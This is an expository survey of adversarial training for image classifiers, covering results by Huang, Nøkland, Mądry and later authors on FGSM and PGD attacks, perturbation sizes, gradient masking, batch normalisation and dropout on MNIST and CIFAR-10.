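LWA did better than Goodfellow's method under every white-box attack, but part of its lead may come from a closer match between training and testing. LWA trained on l2 steps, whereas Goodfellow's method used sign steps and kept clean images in the mixture. On LeNet, LWA led by only 1.0 point under Adv_Loss_Sign, but by nearly 6 points under the two attacks that use l2 steps. The same was true of the two-layer networks, with leads of 0.5 and about 2.5 points. Because the experiment didn't test the step shape and the use of clean images separately, its results don't show which matters more.

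Perturbing a hidden layer instead of the pixels worked less well, giving 64.6% accuracy under Adv_Alpha, compared with 86.2% for LWA on pixels. In contrast, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that they saw an improvement only after perturbing the hidden layers too. Huang and colleagues suggest that a small change to the pixels becomes much larger by the time it reaches the hidden layer, so a network trained to resist only small changes there remains vulnerable.

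### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 network had six convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. Huang and colleagues cropped the images at random to 28 by 28 pixels, subtracted 117 from each colour value and divided the result by 256. They used perturbations with an l2 norm of 0.5, the size RobustBench later adopted for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the 2,352 values of a cropped image, changes each value by about 2.6 levels out of 256.

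| Training method | Clean | Fixed set | Adv_Loss_Sign | Adv_Loss | Adv_Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (plain SGD) | 85.0% | 76.9% | 51.0% | 42.0% | 41.0% |
| Dropout | 88.1% | 77.4% | 57.1% | 48.0% | 46.6% |
| Goodfellow's method with dropout | 85.6% | 81.8% | 79.4% | 74.5% | 73.4% |
| LWA with dropout | 86.4% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

Dropout was slightly more accurate than plain SGD here, by 5.6 points under Adv_Alpha. Adversarial training was far more accurate than either, with a lead of 27 to 28 points over dropout.

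Adding adversarial training to dropout slightly raised clean accuracy on MNIST with LeNet, but lowered it on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, dropout alone reached 88.1%, compared with 85.6% when Goodfellow's method was added and 86.4% when LWA was added. Both adversarially trained networks were still more accurate than plain SGD, which reached 85.0%, but dropout alone is the fairer baseline because both networks also used dropout.

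### How batch normalisation closed most of the gap

Huang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with batch normalisation in the networks, at the same perturbation size:

| Training method, with batch normalisation | Clean | Fixed set | Adv_Loss_Sign | Adv_Loss | Adv_Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (plain SGD) | 88.7% | 79.3% | 76.5% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Dropout | 89.5% | 81.0% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 68.7% |
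| Goodfellow's method with dropout | 88.6% | 85.6% | 82.1% | 77.5% | 75.4% |
| LWA with dropout | 89.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% | 78.5% | 75.9% |
| LWA on a hidden layer, with dropout | 83.2% | 74.6% | 63.6% | 60.4% | 57.4% |

Under Adv_Alpha, plain SGD's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 73.8%, while LWA's barely changed. LWA's lead over plain SGD fell from 34.0 points to 2.1, and its lead over dropout fell from 28.4 points to 7.2. Dropout was now 5.1 points less accurate than plain SGD, and the hidden-layer variant of LWA was less accurate than both. Taken at face value, these results mean that a standard part of modern networks gives nearly all the protection of adversarial training.

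Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network. For each unit, it takes the weighted sums that the unit computes for all the images in a batch, subtracts their mean m and divides by their standard deviation s. It then applies a scale γ and a shift β, which the network learns along with its weights:

a becomes γ(a − m)/s + β

A small constant keeps the divisor away from zero. In a convolutional layer, each filter has one mean and one standard deviation for all positions. At test time, the network normally uses fixed values of m and s from training, so its prediction for one image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

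Batch normalisation clearly changed how the plain network learned, since clean accuracy rose by 3.7 points. It may also have made the network more robust, which would explain the high scores, but later work suggests the opposite. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that it reduced robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise by double-digit percentages on five standard data sets. They link their results to a theoretical analysis in which batch normalisation makes gradients explode, or grow rapidly from layer to layer.

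Another possible cause is gradient masking. If batch normalisation made the loss surface steeper and more sharply curved, the network could look more robust under single-step attacks while actually being less robust, which would reconcile the two sets of results.

The fixed set offers a partial check, because its images don't depend on the tested network's gradients. Plain SGD lost 8.1 points between clean images and the fixed set without batch normalisation and 9.4 points with it, so by this measure batch normalisation gave no protection. LWA lost only 3.3 points without it and 2.7 with it, so the advantage of adversarial training remained. Plain SGD's large improvement with batch normalisation appears only under attacks that use the tested network's own gradients, which is the pattern gradient masking would produce. The check is weak, though, because the fixed images fooled even the plain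 networks fairly rarely, and they came from a network without batch normalisation, whose mistakes a normalised network may not share.

The statistics the network used during the attack may also have played a part. Suppose a perturbed batch raises some unit's weighted sum by 2 on every image. If the network computes m from that batch, m also rises by 2 and the subtraction removes the whole shift. With fixed statistics, the shift passes through to the next layer. A real attack pushes different images in different directions, so subtracting m would remove only the part of the change they share. There is some evidence that adversarial images shift these statistics. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) cites work by Xie and colleagues, who obtained very good clean accuracy by using separate batch-normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images during training.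 It is unclear from the account of the 2015 experiment which statistics the networks used when the attack computed its gradients and when the networks classified the results.

Gradient masking seems the most likely of these explanations, given the fixed-set scores and the later results of Galloway and colleagues. A multi-step attack on the same networks would have tested it directly, but the paper reports none. It is safest to treat the 73.8% as an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy, which may be far lower.

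### Single runs, one size and no separate tuning set

The same caution applies to the other figures, especially those for the adversarially trained networks, which were tested with the same kind of single-step attack they had trained on. Their true robust accuracy at these perturbation sizes could be well below 86.2% on the two-layer MNIST network or 75.0% on CIFAR-10. The plain networks' accuracy can't fall as far, since this simple attack already reduced it to 7.4% on the two-layer network.

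The tables give one figure for each network, with no spread over random seeds. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone can move the difference between two accuracies near 75% by about half a point in either direction, and sometimes by a full point. Retraining from a different random start could move it further. The 0.5-point difference between Goodfellow's method and LWA in the batch-normalised networks is therefore weak evidence that either method is better. The 28-point lead over dropout without batch normalisation is too large for such variation to explain.

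Huang and colleagues divided each data set into 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, which they also call a validation set. They don't describe a third set for choosing settings such as the learning rate or the number of epochs. If they made those choices on the same 10,000 images, the reported accuracies would be slightly too high, and the comparison would favour whichever method they tuned most.

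Dropout's effect is the least consistent result in the paper. Under Adv_Alpha, dropout was 11.9 points more accurate than plain SGD on the two-layer network and 5.6 points more accurate on CIFAR-10, but 1.2 points less accurate on LeNet and 5.1 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation. The two-layer network also had more units when trained with dropout. Adversarial training on pixels beat both dropout and plain SGD in all four comparisons.

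### Nøkland's transfer test

In a smaller study from the same year, *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, Nøkland (2015) tested whether adversarial training without dropout could replace other methods of reducing overfitting. Back-propagation computes the gradients for SGD, and what the paper calls "standard back-propagation" amounts to plain SGD training.

The method, "adversarial back-propagation", computes an FGSM perturbation for each batch and trains on the perturbed images alone. The extra forward and backward pass lengthened each epoch by roughly 70%. Because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, the perturbation keeps its full size even when the gradient is tiny, so the network can keep learning after its loss on clean training images approaches zero. The error on those clean images also fell to zero, although the network never trained on them directly.

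For the robustness test, Nøkland trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units by standard back-propagation and used it to compute FGSM examples from MNIST validation images. Two other networks of the same size then classified them:

| FGSM size | Error with standard back-propagation | Error with adversarial back-propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 22% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 47% | 18% |

The equal perturbation sizes are an advantage over the two-layer comparison by Huang and colleagues. Adversarial training also worked at sizes well above the ε of 0.08 used in training. But this was a fairly weak transfer attack. The plain network misclassified only 22% of the images at ε = 0.25, whereas the white-box attack of 2014 caused an error of 89.4% in a maxout network at the same ε.

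At ε = 0.50, an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier's true robust accuracy can be much above 10%. The adversarially trained network got 82% of the perturbed images right, so the attack must have missed most of the errors that exist. The figures show that this network shared fewer mistakes with the network used for the attack, but they are weak evidence of its worst-case accuracy. Nøkland did not include a dropout network in this test.

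### Clean errors with dropout, adversarial training and both

Most of the study concerns clean images. On MNIST, Nøkland got an error of 0.78% with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative sums and leave positive ones unchanged, compared with 1.40% for standard back-propagation. A network with two layers of 400 of these units had an error of 0.83%, compared with 0.95% for a published dropout network with 8,192 units per layer. The comparison is less controlled than it appears from the small spreads over five runs, because these baselines came from other papers with different network sizes and settings, and the first experiments used the test set.

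On CIFAR-10, Nøkland tested all four combinations of dropout and adversarial training. The errors are for clean images, averaged over five runs. "Simple" preprocessing subtracts the data's mean and divides by its standard deviation, while whitening also removes the correlations between pixels.

| Training method | Fully connected, simple | Convolutional, whitened | Convolutional, simple |
|---|---|---|---|
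| Back-propagation | 40.57 ± 0.33% | 14.50 ± 0.11% | 15.65 ± 0.15% |
| Dropout | 39.51 ± 0.31% | 12.97 ± 0.23% | 15.95 ± 0.27% |
| Adversarial training | 38.87 ± 0.18% | 13.62 ± 0.14% | 17.09 ± 0.30% |
| Both | 39.00 ± 0.35% | 12.55 ± 0.20% | 16.00 ± 0.46% |

In the fully connected network, adversarial training alone had the lowest error, and combining it with dropout gave a slightly higher error. In the convolutional network on whitened images, dropout helped more than adversarial training, and the two together helped most. With simple preprocessing, the same convolutional network had its lowest error with neither method, and adversarial training alone raised its error by 1.4 points.

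Nøkland explains the improvements through the margin, which is the distance from a training image to the nearest boundary between classes. The perturbation moves an image roughly toward the closest boundary, so training the network to classify the perturbed image correctly pushes that boundary away. The next time the network trains on that image, a boundary in another direction may be closest, and training pushes that one away too. This account fits the MNIST results, but it doesn't explain why the benefit on CIFAR-10 depended so strongly on the preprocessing.

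These CIFAR-10 figures don't measure robustness, because Nøkland attacked none of the networks. For adversarial training, Nøkland used the perturbation sizes that gave the best results on a validation set, 0.03 for the fully connected network and 0.01 for the convolutional one. With simple preprocessing, 0.01 corresponds to less than one grey level in the original image, and its l2 length is well below the 0.5 that Huang and colleagues used in their attacks. The smaller perturbation may be why adding adversarial training to dropout left clean accuracy unchanged or slightly higher in Nøkland's convolutional networks but lowered it by about two points in Huang's network.

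## The 2017 experiments with a multi-step attack and a range of perturbation sizes

Goodfellow, Huang and Nøkland tested their networks with single-step attacks. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used the multi-step attack PGD for training and testing. A wide CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples was 45.8% accurate under a 20-step attack of size 8/255. The same type of network was 3.5% accurate after plain SGD training and 0.0% accurate after training on FGSM examples. The comparison includes no dropout network.

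### PGD step by step

PGD starts at a random point in the allowed region around an image and repeats one rule:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Each step moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed region. For an l-infinity limit, the projection sets any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. For an l2 limit, the attack steps along the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shortens any change that is longer than ε.

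Take an image with two pixels, a and b, that both start at 0.5. With ε = 0.3, each can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the loss is a − 4(b − 0.35)², so it rises as a gets brighter and is highest when b is 0.35. Two PGD steps with α = 0.2 might go like this:

| Stage | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Random start | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| After step 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
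| After step 2, before projection | 1.0 | 0.3 | (outside the region) |
| After step 2, with projection | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.79 |

In step 1 the gradient is positive for both pixels, so both get brighter. This moves b past the value where the loss peaks, so step 2 moves b back while the projection holds a at 0.8. FGSM would move both pixels by the full 0.3 from the original image, to 0.8 and 0.2. That also takes b past the peak and gives a loss of 0.71, compared with the region's maximum of 0.80.

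A restart repeats the search from a new random point, and the attack succeeds on an image if any search finds an error. Mądry and colleagues used restarts for testing but not for training, because each image already gets a new random start in every epoch. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as plain SGD.

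### Why the worst point found can train the network

Training has to change θ to reduce the worst-case loss, even though the worst perturbation itself depends on θ. Suppose an image has only two allowed perturbations, with losses of 2.0 and 1.2. After any small enough change in θ, the first still has the higher loss, so the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient of the loss on the first perturbation. Danskin's theorem extends this reasoning to infinitely many allowed perturbations, provided that one of them is the single worst.

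The argument can fail when perturbations tie for the highest loss. If two perturbations have losses of 1 + θ and 1 − θ, they tie at θ = 0, and lowering either loss raises the other. Mądry and colleagues state that the gradient at any of the tied points gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. But their proof shows only that the loss rises in the opposite direction, and when there are ties it can rise in both.

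A more practical difficulty is that PGD may stop at a local peak of the loss when there is a higher one elsewhere. The argument then holds only for a smaller region in which the local peak is the highest point, and training may not lower the higher one.

The group therefore examined how much the peaks differ. For five test images from each data set, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts per image. The searches ended about as far apart as random points in the region, but their final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, and that a network resistant to PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that there could still be isolated higher peaks that gradient steps rarely reach.

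### Results on MNIST

The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. When the group trained it on clean images only, its clean accuracy was 99.2%, but FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced this to 6.4%. They then trained the same architecture on PGD examples of size 0.3, using 40 steps of 0.01. The trained network had these accuracies:

| Attack, ε = 0.3 | Starts | Network used to compute it | Accuracy |
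|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | – | The tested network | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | The tested network | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | The tested network | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | The tested network | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | The tested network | 89.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | A separately trained copy | 95.7% |
| FGSM | – | A different architecture | 95.4% |
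| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | A different architecture | 96.4% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under white-box FGSM from 6.4% to 95.6%. The architecture was the same, so network size can't explain the difference, though it might in some of the earlier MNIST comparisons. Running PGD with more steps and more starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%, so the longer search found errors that the shorter one had missed.

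Croce and Hein later tested an MNIST network from the same group that had a clean accuracy of 98.53%. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 88.50%, slightly below the 89.62% originally reported. The gradient-free Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while each of the two PGD variants reduced it only to 90.57%.

The network's first layer may explain why gradients were less effective. Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only three of the layer's 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for each pixel x, where α and β are now learned constants, so it outputs zero for every pixel below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.35, an attacker who can brighten a black pixel by only 0.3 can't change the filter's output. The gradient for that pixel is also zero, so this is a form of gradient masking.

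Training produced these thresholds without anyone specifying them. The group then built them into networks by hand, along with the other features they had noticed, and trained those networks without adversarial examples. A simple PGD attack fooled these networks on every test image.

### CIFAR-10 and the effect of network size

For CIFAR-10, the group used a residual network, in which shortcuts carry values past some of the layers, and a version with layers ten times as wide. They trained both in three ways, with the same random cropping and flipping of the images. PGD training used seven steps of two grey levels each, within a limit of eight levels. All attacks in this table are white-box and have the same limit, 8/255.

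| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, plain SGD | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, plain SGD | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

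The networks trained on FGSM examples look far better than the others when tested only with FGSM. They classify perturbed images more accurately than clean ones, which should not happen if the perturbation makes images harder to classify. When tested with PGD, they misclassify every image. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of perturbed images, and that the network overfits to them. Later researchers studied sudden failures of this kind under the name "catastrophic overfitting". FGSM training can still work with small perturbations, because the loss is then often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar examples.

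With PGD training, widening the network raised accuracy by 7.9 points on clean images but only 2.1 points under the 20-step attack. The average loss on perturbed training images fell from 1.11 in the simple network to 0.0218 in the wide one, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.98 for the correct label. The wide network thus had enough capacity to fit the perturbed training set almost perfectly, but it still misclassified about half of the perturbed test images.

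On MNIST, the group started with a small network, with two and four filters in its convolutional layers and 64 fully connected units, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks learned to classify digits when trained on clean images, but when trained on PGD examples they gave every image the same label, because they were too small to represent the more complicated boundary that robustness requires.

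Transfer attacks gave a less consistent ranking. In this table, the group computed seven-step PGD examples on one wide network and tested them on another that they had trained from a different random start:

| Training of the network used to compute the examples | Accuracy of a plain SGD network | Accuracy of a PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 0.0% | 86.0% |
| PGD examples | 79.7% | 64.2% |

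On examples generated from a PGD-trained network, the plain SGD network was the more accurate of the two by 15.5 points. The two types of network seem to make different mistakes, so a transfer attack mainly lowers the accuracy of networks trained like its source network. A comparison that uses a single source network can therefore favour either method, depending on how that network was trained.

The white-box result for PGD training held up well. Croce and Hein measured an accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, three points below the 47.04% originally reported, for a network with a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The conjecture that PGD comes close to the best gradient attack was roughly right for this network.

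### Accuracy as the test perturbation grows

All these figures come from one perturbation size per data set. Mądry and colleagues also plotted the accuracy of their PGD-trained networks against a range of sizes ε. In the l-infinity norm, the curves run from 0 to 0.4 for MNIST and from 0 to 30 grey levels for CIFAR-10. The attacks took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, for a total distance of 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the allowed region of width 2ε.

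Both networks were at least as accurate at perturbation sizes below the training size as at the training size. At larger sizes, accuracy declined smoothly on CIFAR-10 but dropped sharply on MNIST. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) reported that an MNIST network trained at 0.3 had 91% accuracy at 0.3 but only 15% at 0.4. The learned thresholds probably explain this drop. With a threshold of 0.35, a change of 0.3 to a black pixel has no effect, but a change of 0.4 exceeds the threshold, and most of the pixels in a digit image are black.

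Each point on such a curve shows the robust accuracy at one ε, which is the share of images that are classified correctly and lie farther than ε from an error. An image's distance from an error is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes the network to misclassify it. In the 20-step results for the wide CIFAR-10 networks, 95.2% of the test images were classified correctly after plain SGD training, but 91.7 percentage points of this share lay within 8/255 of an error. After PGD training, 87.3% were classified correctly, and only 41.5 points lay that close.

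These figures imply that the two curves cross. At ε = 0, plain SGD leads by 7.9 points, because PGD training at this size lowers clean accuracy. At 8/255, PGD training leads by 42.3 points. If both curves were straight, they would cross at about 1.3/255, though real curves bend. Plain SGD leads only over a small range of perturbation sizes, and in some of the MNIST experiments from 2014 and 2015, the adversarially trained networks were more accurate even on clean images.

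The accuracy gap between the adversarially trained network and the plain one is widest at intermediate perturbation sizes. Once the plain network's accuracy reaches zero, the gap equals the adversarially trained network's accuracy, which can only fall as ε grows. The gap must therefore be widest at or below the ε where the plain network's accuracy first reaches zero. For these CIFAR-10 networks, it is probably widest somewhat below 8/255, since the plain network's accuracy was already almost zero there.

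Both methods fail at much larger perturbation sizes. Shaeiri and colleagues report that another CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained at 8/255, had 53% accuracy at that size, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255. A plain network with 3.5% accuracy at 8/255 can't do better at a larger size, because every change allowed at 8/255 is still allowed there. The advantage of adversarial training is therefore at least 14 points at 16/255 and at most 1 point at 32/255.

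A result at a single perturbation size can't show any of this, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends full curves. It also recommends plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps, since one defence may fail after ten steps and another only after a hundred. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats the curve of accuracy against perturbation size as the main tool for evaluating robustness. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, and estimates the whole curve from the sizes of these changes.

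### Checking the attack with very large perturbations

The curve also tests the attack. With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace a picture of a frog with a picture of a deer. The label in the test set is still "frog", so a classifier that recognises the deer counts as wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends extending the curve until accuracy reaches 0%. If an unlimited attack still fails on some images, the attack is flawed. The only exception is a classifier whose label for some images stays the same whatever the perturbation, such as one that always gives the same answer.

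In the l-infinity norm, a problem should appear at even smaller perturbation sizes, because a change of 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey. Shaeiri and colleagues were surprised that they could train networks on MNIST at sizes of 0.5 and above. If the training loss is low at these sizes, the attack used in training must have failed to find the grey image.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues failed this kind of check in the l2 norm. They had trained it against l-infinity perturbations of 0.3, then tested it with l2 perturbations of up to about 6. PGD found hardly any errors, even at 4.5. In an earlier version of the paper, they took this as evidence of substantial resistance to l2 perturbations, although they noted that changes of this size could confuse people too.

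For the final version, the group added the Decision Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predictions, not its gradients. It found many errors that PGD had missed, probably because the threshold filters had masked the gradients that PGD relies on. The group concluded that PGD had greatly overestimated the network's l2 robustness. The network was still more robust than a plain one under l2 attacks.

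*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) shows that such estimates can be far off. An established attack by Carlini and Wagner needed a median l2 change of 3.24 to make the MNIST network misclassify an image, but the paper's new attack needed only 1.15. At least half of the images could therefore be misclassified after a change of 1.15 or less, which is below the l2 size of 1.5 that Huang and colleagues used in 2015. When two attacks give different accuracy curves for the same network, the lower curve is closer to the network's true worst-case accuracy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares attacks this way using the area under the curve, where a smaller area means a stronger attack.

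Accuracy that rises with ε is another warning sign. True robust accuracy can't increase with ε, but accuracy under FGSM can, because FGSM always moves the full distance and tests a single point. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) plotted FGSM accuracy against ε for a network that had failed during single-step training at 8/255. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. The network had learned to resist steps of certain lengths but still made errors at shorter distances. The researchers call this "epsilon overfitting" and attribute it to training with a fixed, fairly large perturbation that varies too little in size or direction.

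### Training for larger perturbations

Shaeiri and colleagues found that training on larger perturbations does not extend robustness to them when training starts from random weights. On MNIST, the loss on perturbed training images hardly fell at perturbation sizes above about 0.35, and changing the architecture, optimiser, learning rate or attack settings made little difference.

Training at the larger ε worked when it started from a network already trained on adversarial examples at a smaller ε, and it took only five more epochs. Starting from a network trained on clean images did not work, but increasing ε gradually during training did. Measurements of the loss may explain why the starting point mattered. Along the straight line from random initial weights to the final ones, the loss at a large ε had bumps that could stop gradient descent, but it was much smoother along the path from the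 adversarially trained weights.

| Data set and training size | Clean | At the usual size | At a larger size | At the largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98% | 91% (0.3) | 15% (0.4) | – |
| MNIST, 0.3 then 0.4 | 98% | 94% (0.3) | 90% (0.4) | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87% | 53% (8/255) | 18% (16/255) | 1% (32/255) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 then 16/255 | 75% | 56% (8/255) | 32% (16/255) | 10% (32/255) |
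| CIFAR-10, 8/255 then 32/255 | 33% | 28% (8/255) | 24% (16/255) | 16% (32/255) |

On MNIST, the method moved the sharp drop in accuracy to a larger perturbation size with no visible drawback. On CIFAR-10, training with perturbations up to 32/255 produced a network that was poor at every size. The results for the extended networks come from PGD with 200 steps. The 90% figure is less certain than it looks, because the same group found at 0.5 that PGD can fail on MNIST at large sizes.

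CIFAR-10 is difficult partly because large perturbations can change which label is correct. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, observe that changes of 8/255 are imperceptible, while changes of 32/255 are visible and often alter what a person would call the image. At 16/255, some perturbed images look unchanged and others look partly like another class. If an attack makes a frog look partly like a deer, adversarial training still trains the network to label it "frog", which conflicts with what the network learns from real deer. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) similarly argues that l-infinity changes of 0.125, or about 32/255, can alter an image's true class, which would make training against them impossible.

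The size at which this starts varies between images and between data sets. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images change class for a human viewer at smaller perturbation sizes than high-contrast ones. For SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they put the limit for imperceptible changes at 4/255.

They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four methods, once with perturbations of 8/255 and once with 16/255. Besides PGD training, they tested "friendly" adversarial training, which stops the attack early and lets it grow stronger over the epochs. TRADES adds a penalty to the clean loss when the network's outputs differ between clean and perturbed images, and AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and under GAMA-PGD, a strong gradient attack, at 16/255.

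| Method | Trained at 8, tested at 8 | Trained at 16, tested at 8 | Trained at 8, tested at 16 | Trained at 16, tested at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 48.6% | 46.2% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Friendly training | 48.1% | 47.3% | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| TRADES | 49.4% | 35.1% | 19.3% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 49.9% | 40.6% | 19.7% | 15.9% |

Training with the larger perturbation size raised the accuracy of PGD training and friendly training at 16/255 and lowered it slightly at 8/255. It lowered the accuracy of TRADES and AWP at both sizes, so training at a given size doesn't guarantee the best accuracy at that size. Clean accuracy fell with all four methods, and with PGD training it fell from 81.1% to 64.9%.

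Addepalli and colleagues also retested the five-epoch extension from Shaeiri's group, with settings that kept clean accuracy near 80%. Against two gradient-free attacks at 16/255, the extended network had 25.1% accuracy and a network with ordinary PGD training had 25.4%. Much of the earlier improvement at 16/255 may therefore have come from giving up clean accuracy.

Their own method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, does not train the network to predict the original label when the perturbation may have changed the image's class. Training proceeds in the usual way for perturbations up to 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of perturbed image. The first kind must look similar to the original, and the network is trained to give the same output as on the clean image. The second kind may look different, and the training target is a mixture of the network's outputs on the clean image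 and on a strongly perturbed one.

In a wide residual network, this method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255 and from 23.1% to 26.6% at 16/255, compared with AWP. Clean accuracy stayed at 85.3%. Under gradient-free attacks at 16/255, accuracy rose from 30.9% to 35.3%. Addepalli and colleagues prefer gradient-free attacks at large perturbation sizes, because gradient attacks on robust networks tend to produce images that really resemble another class, which makes AutoAttack too severe a test at 16/255. Gradient-free attacks mostly leave the class recognisable, but they are also weaker, so they may be too lenient.

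A perturbation limit of 8/255 was still a common choice for CIFAR-10 in 2026, and Teymourian and colleagues used it in training unless they stated otherwise. Their method varies the perturbation size within that limit by drawing a separate random step size, between zero and a maximum, for each colour value. It lowers the maximum when the loss surface curves sharply.

On CIFAR-10, the maximum stayed at its highest setting for almost all of training. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, the method had to keep adjusting it, and without these adjustments accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. A perturbation of 8/255 is thus moderate for CIFAR-10 but already difficult for PathMNIST.

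## Later tests of dropout, alone and combined with adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues did not test dropout networks, and in the 2015 comparison dropout raised accuracy on perturbed images in some networks and lowered it in others. In later experiments, dropout alone added almost nothing to accuracy under strong attacks. Combined with single-step adversarial training, dropout can keep accuracy under PGD from collapsing, but only if it is applied to the right layers. None of these experiments measured what dropout adds to multi-step adversarial training.

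### The noise that dropout adds to a linear score

A linear classifier shows why dropout protects so little. Its score is s = w·x + b. During training, input dropout multiplies each input xᵢ by rᵢ/q, where rᵢ is 1 with probability q (the input is kept) and 0 otherwise. Dividing by q keeps the average score the same as without dropout, so the weights need no rescaling at test time.

The factor rᵢ/q has a mean of 1. Its square has a mean of q/q² = 1/q, so its variance is 1/q − 1, or (1 − q)/q. The masks for different inputs are independent, and their variances therefore add up:

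Var(s) = (1 − q)/q · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

The earlier classifier has 784 weights of ±0.05. For an image with 150 white pixels of value 1 and 634 black pixels of value 0, setting q = 0.5 makes the first factor 1 and the sum 150 × 0.0025 = 0.375. The standard deviation of the score is then about 0.61. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.1 can shift the score by up to 3.92, more than six times as much.

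If clipping blocks half of these changes, the worst-case shift is 1.96. Even then, fewer than one dropout mask in a thousand moves the score that far in the harmful direction.

Dropout also doesn't change most of the pixels that the attacker uses, because they are black. A black pixel has the value 0 whether dropout keeps or removes it, so dropout never trains the classifier on a slightly brighter version of it. In the example, the black pixels account for 3.17 of the 3.92 before clipping. If a pixel is black in every training image, the gradient for its weight is zero under both plain SGD and dropout, so the weight keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it. Adversarial training shrinks it because the penalty ε‖w‖₁ applies to every weight, whatever the pixel's value.

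The noise that dropout does add mostly averages out. For small variances, it raises the average logistic loss by about

½ · P(1 − P) · Var(s)

where P is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. For an image with a score of 2 on the correct side, P is 0.88 and the increase is about 0.02. The worst-case change of 0.1 per pixel raises the loss on the same image by 1.93, nearly a hundred times as much. Dropout therefore puts only slight pressure on the weights. This pressure does favour smaller weights on bright pixels, so dropout could make a network a little less sensitive, much as weight decay can.

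The same formula describes dropout on a hidden layer if x stands for that layer's outputs. Units that output zero again contribute no noise, but an attacker may be able to activate them by changing the image.

### Dropout without adversarial training

*Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (Vivek and Babu, 2020) reports the most direct test on images. They trained a small convolutional network on clean MNIST images with a range of dropout probabilities, placing dropout either after the fully connected layer only, as is usual, or after every non-linear layer. Neither placement made the network significantly more robust than the one without dropout under 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3, which reduced accuracy to 0.01% with plain training.

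Dropout on the input pixels did not reduce the error on adversarial examples in an experiment by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They trained two MNIST networks without adversarial examples, identical except that one dropped 20% of its inputs. Under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.3, the network with input dropout had an error of 85.0%, compared with 75.7% for the one without. Both networks also dropped half of the units in a later layer, so the comparison tests only input dropout.

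Dropout did help in some tests, depending on the attack. *Defensive Dropout for Hardening Deep Neural Networks under Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) used targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network gives a particular wrong label. On CIFAR-10, training with a dropout rate of 0.5 cut the success rate of targeted FGSM from 32.5% to 15.9%, even with dropout switched off at test time. On MNIST, a rate of 0.7 cut it from 40.7% to 22.7%.

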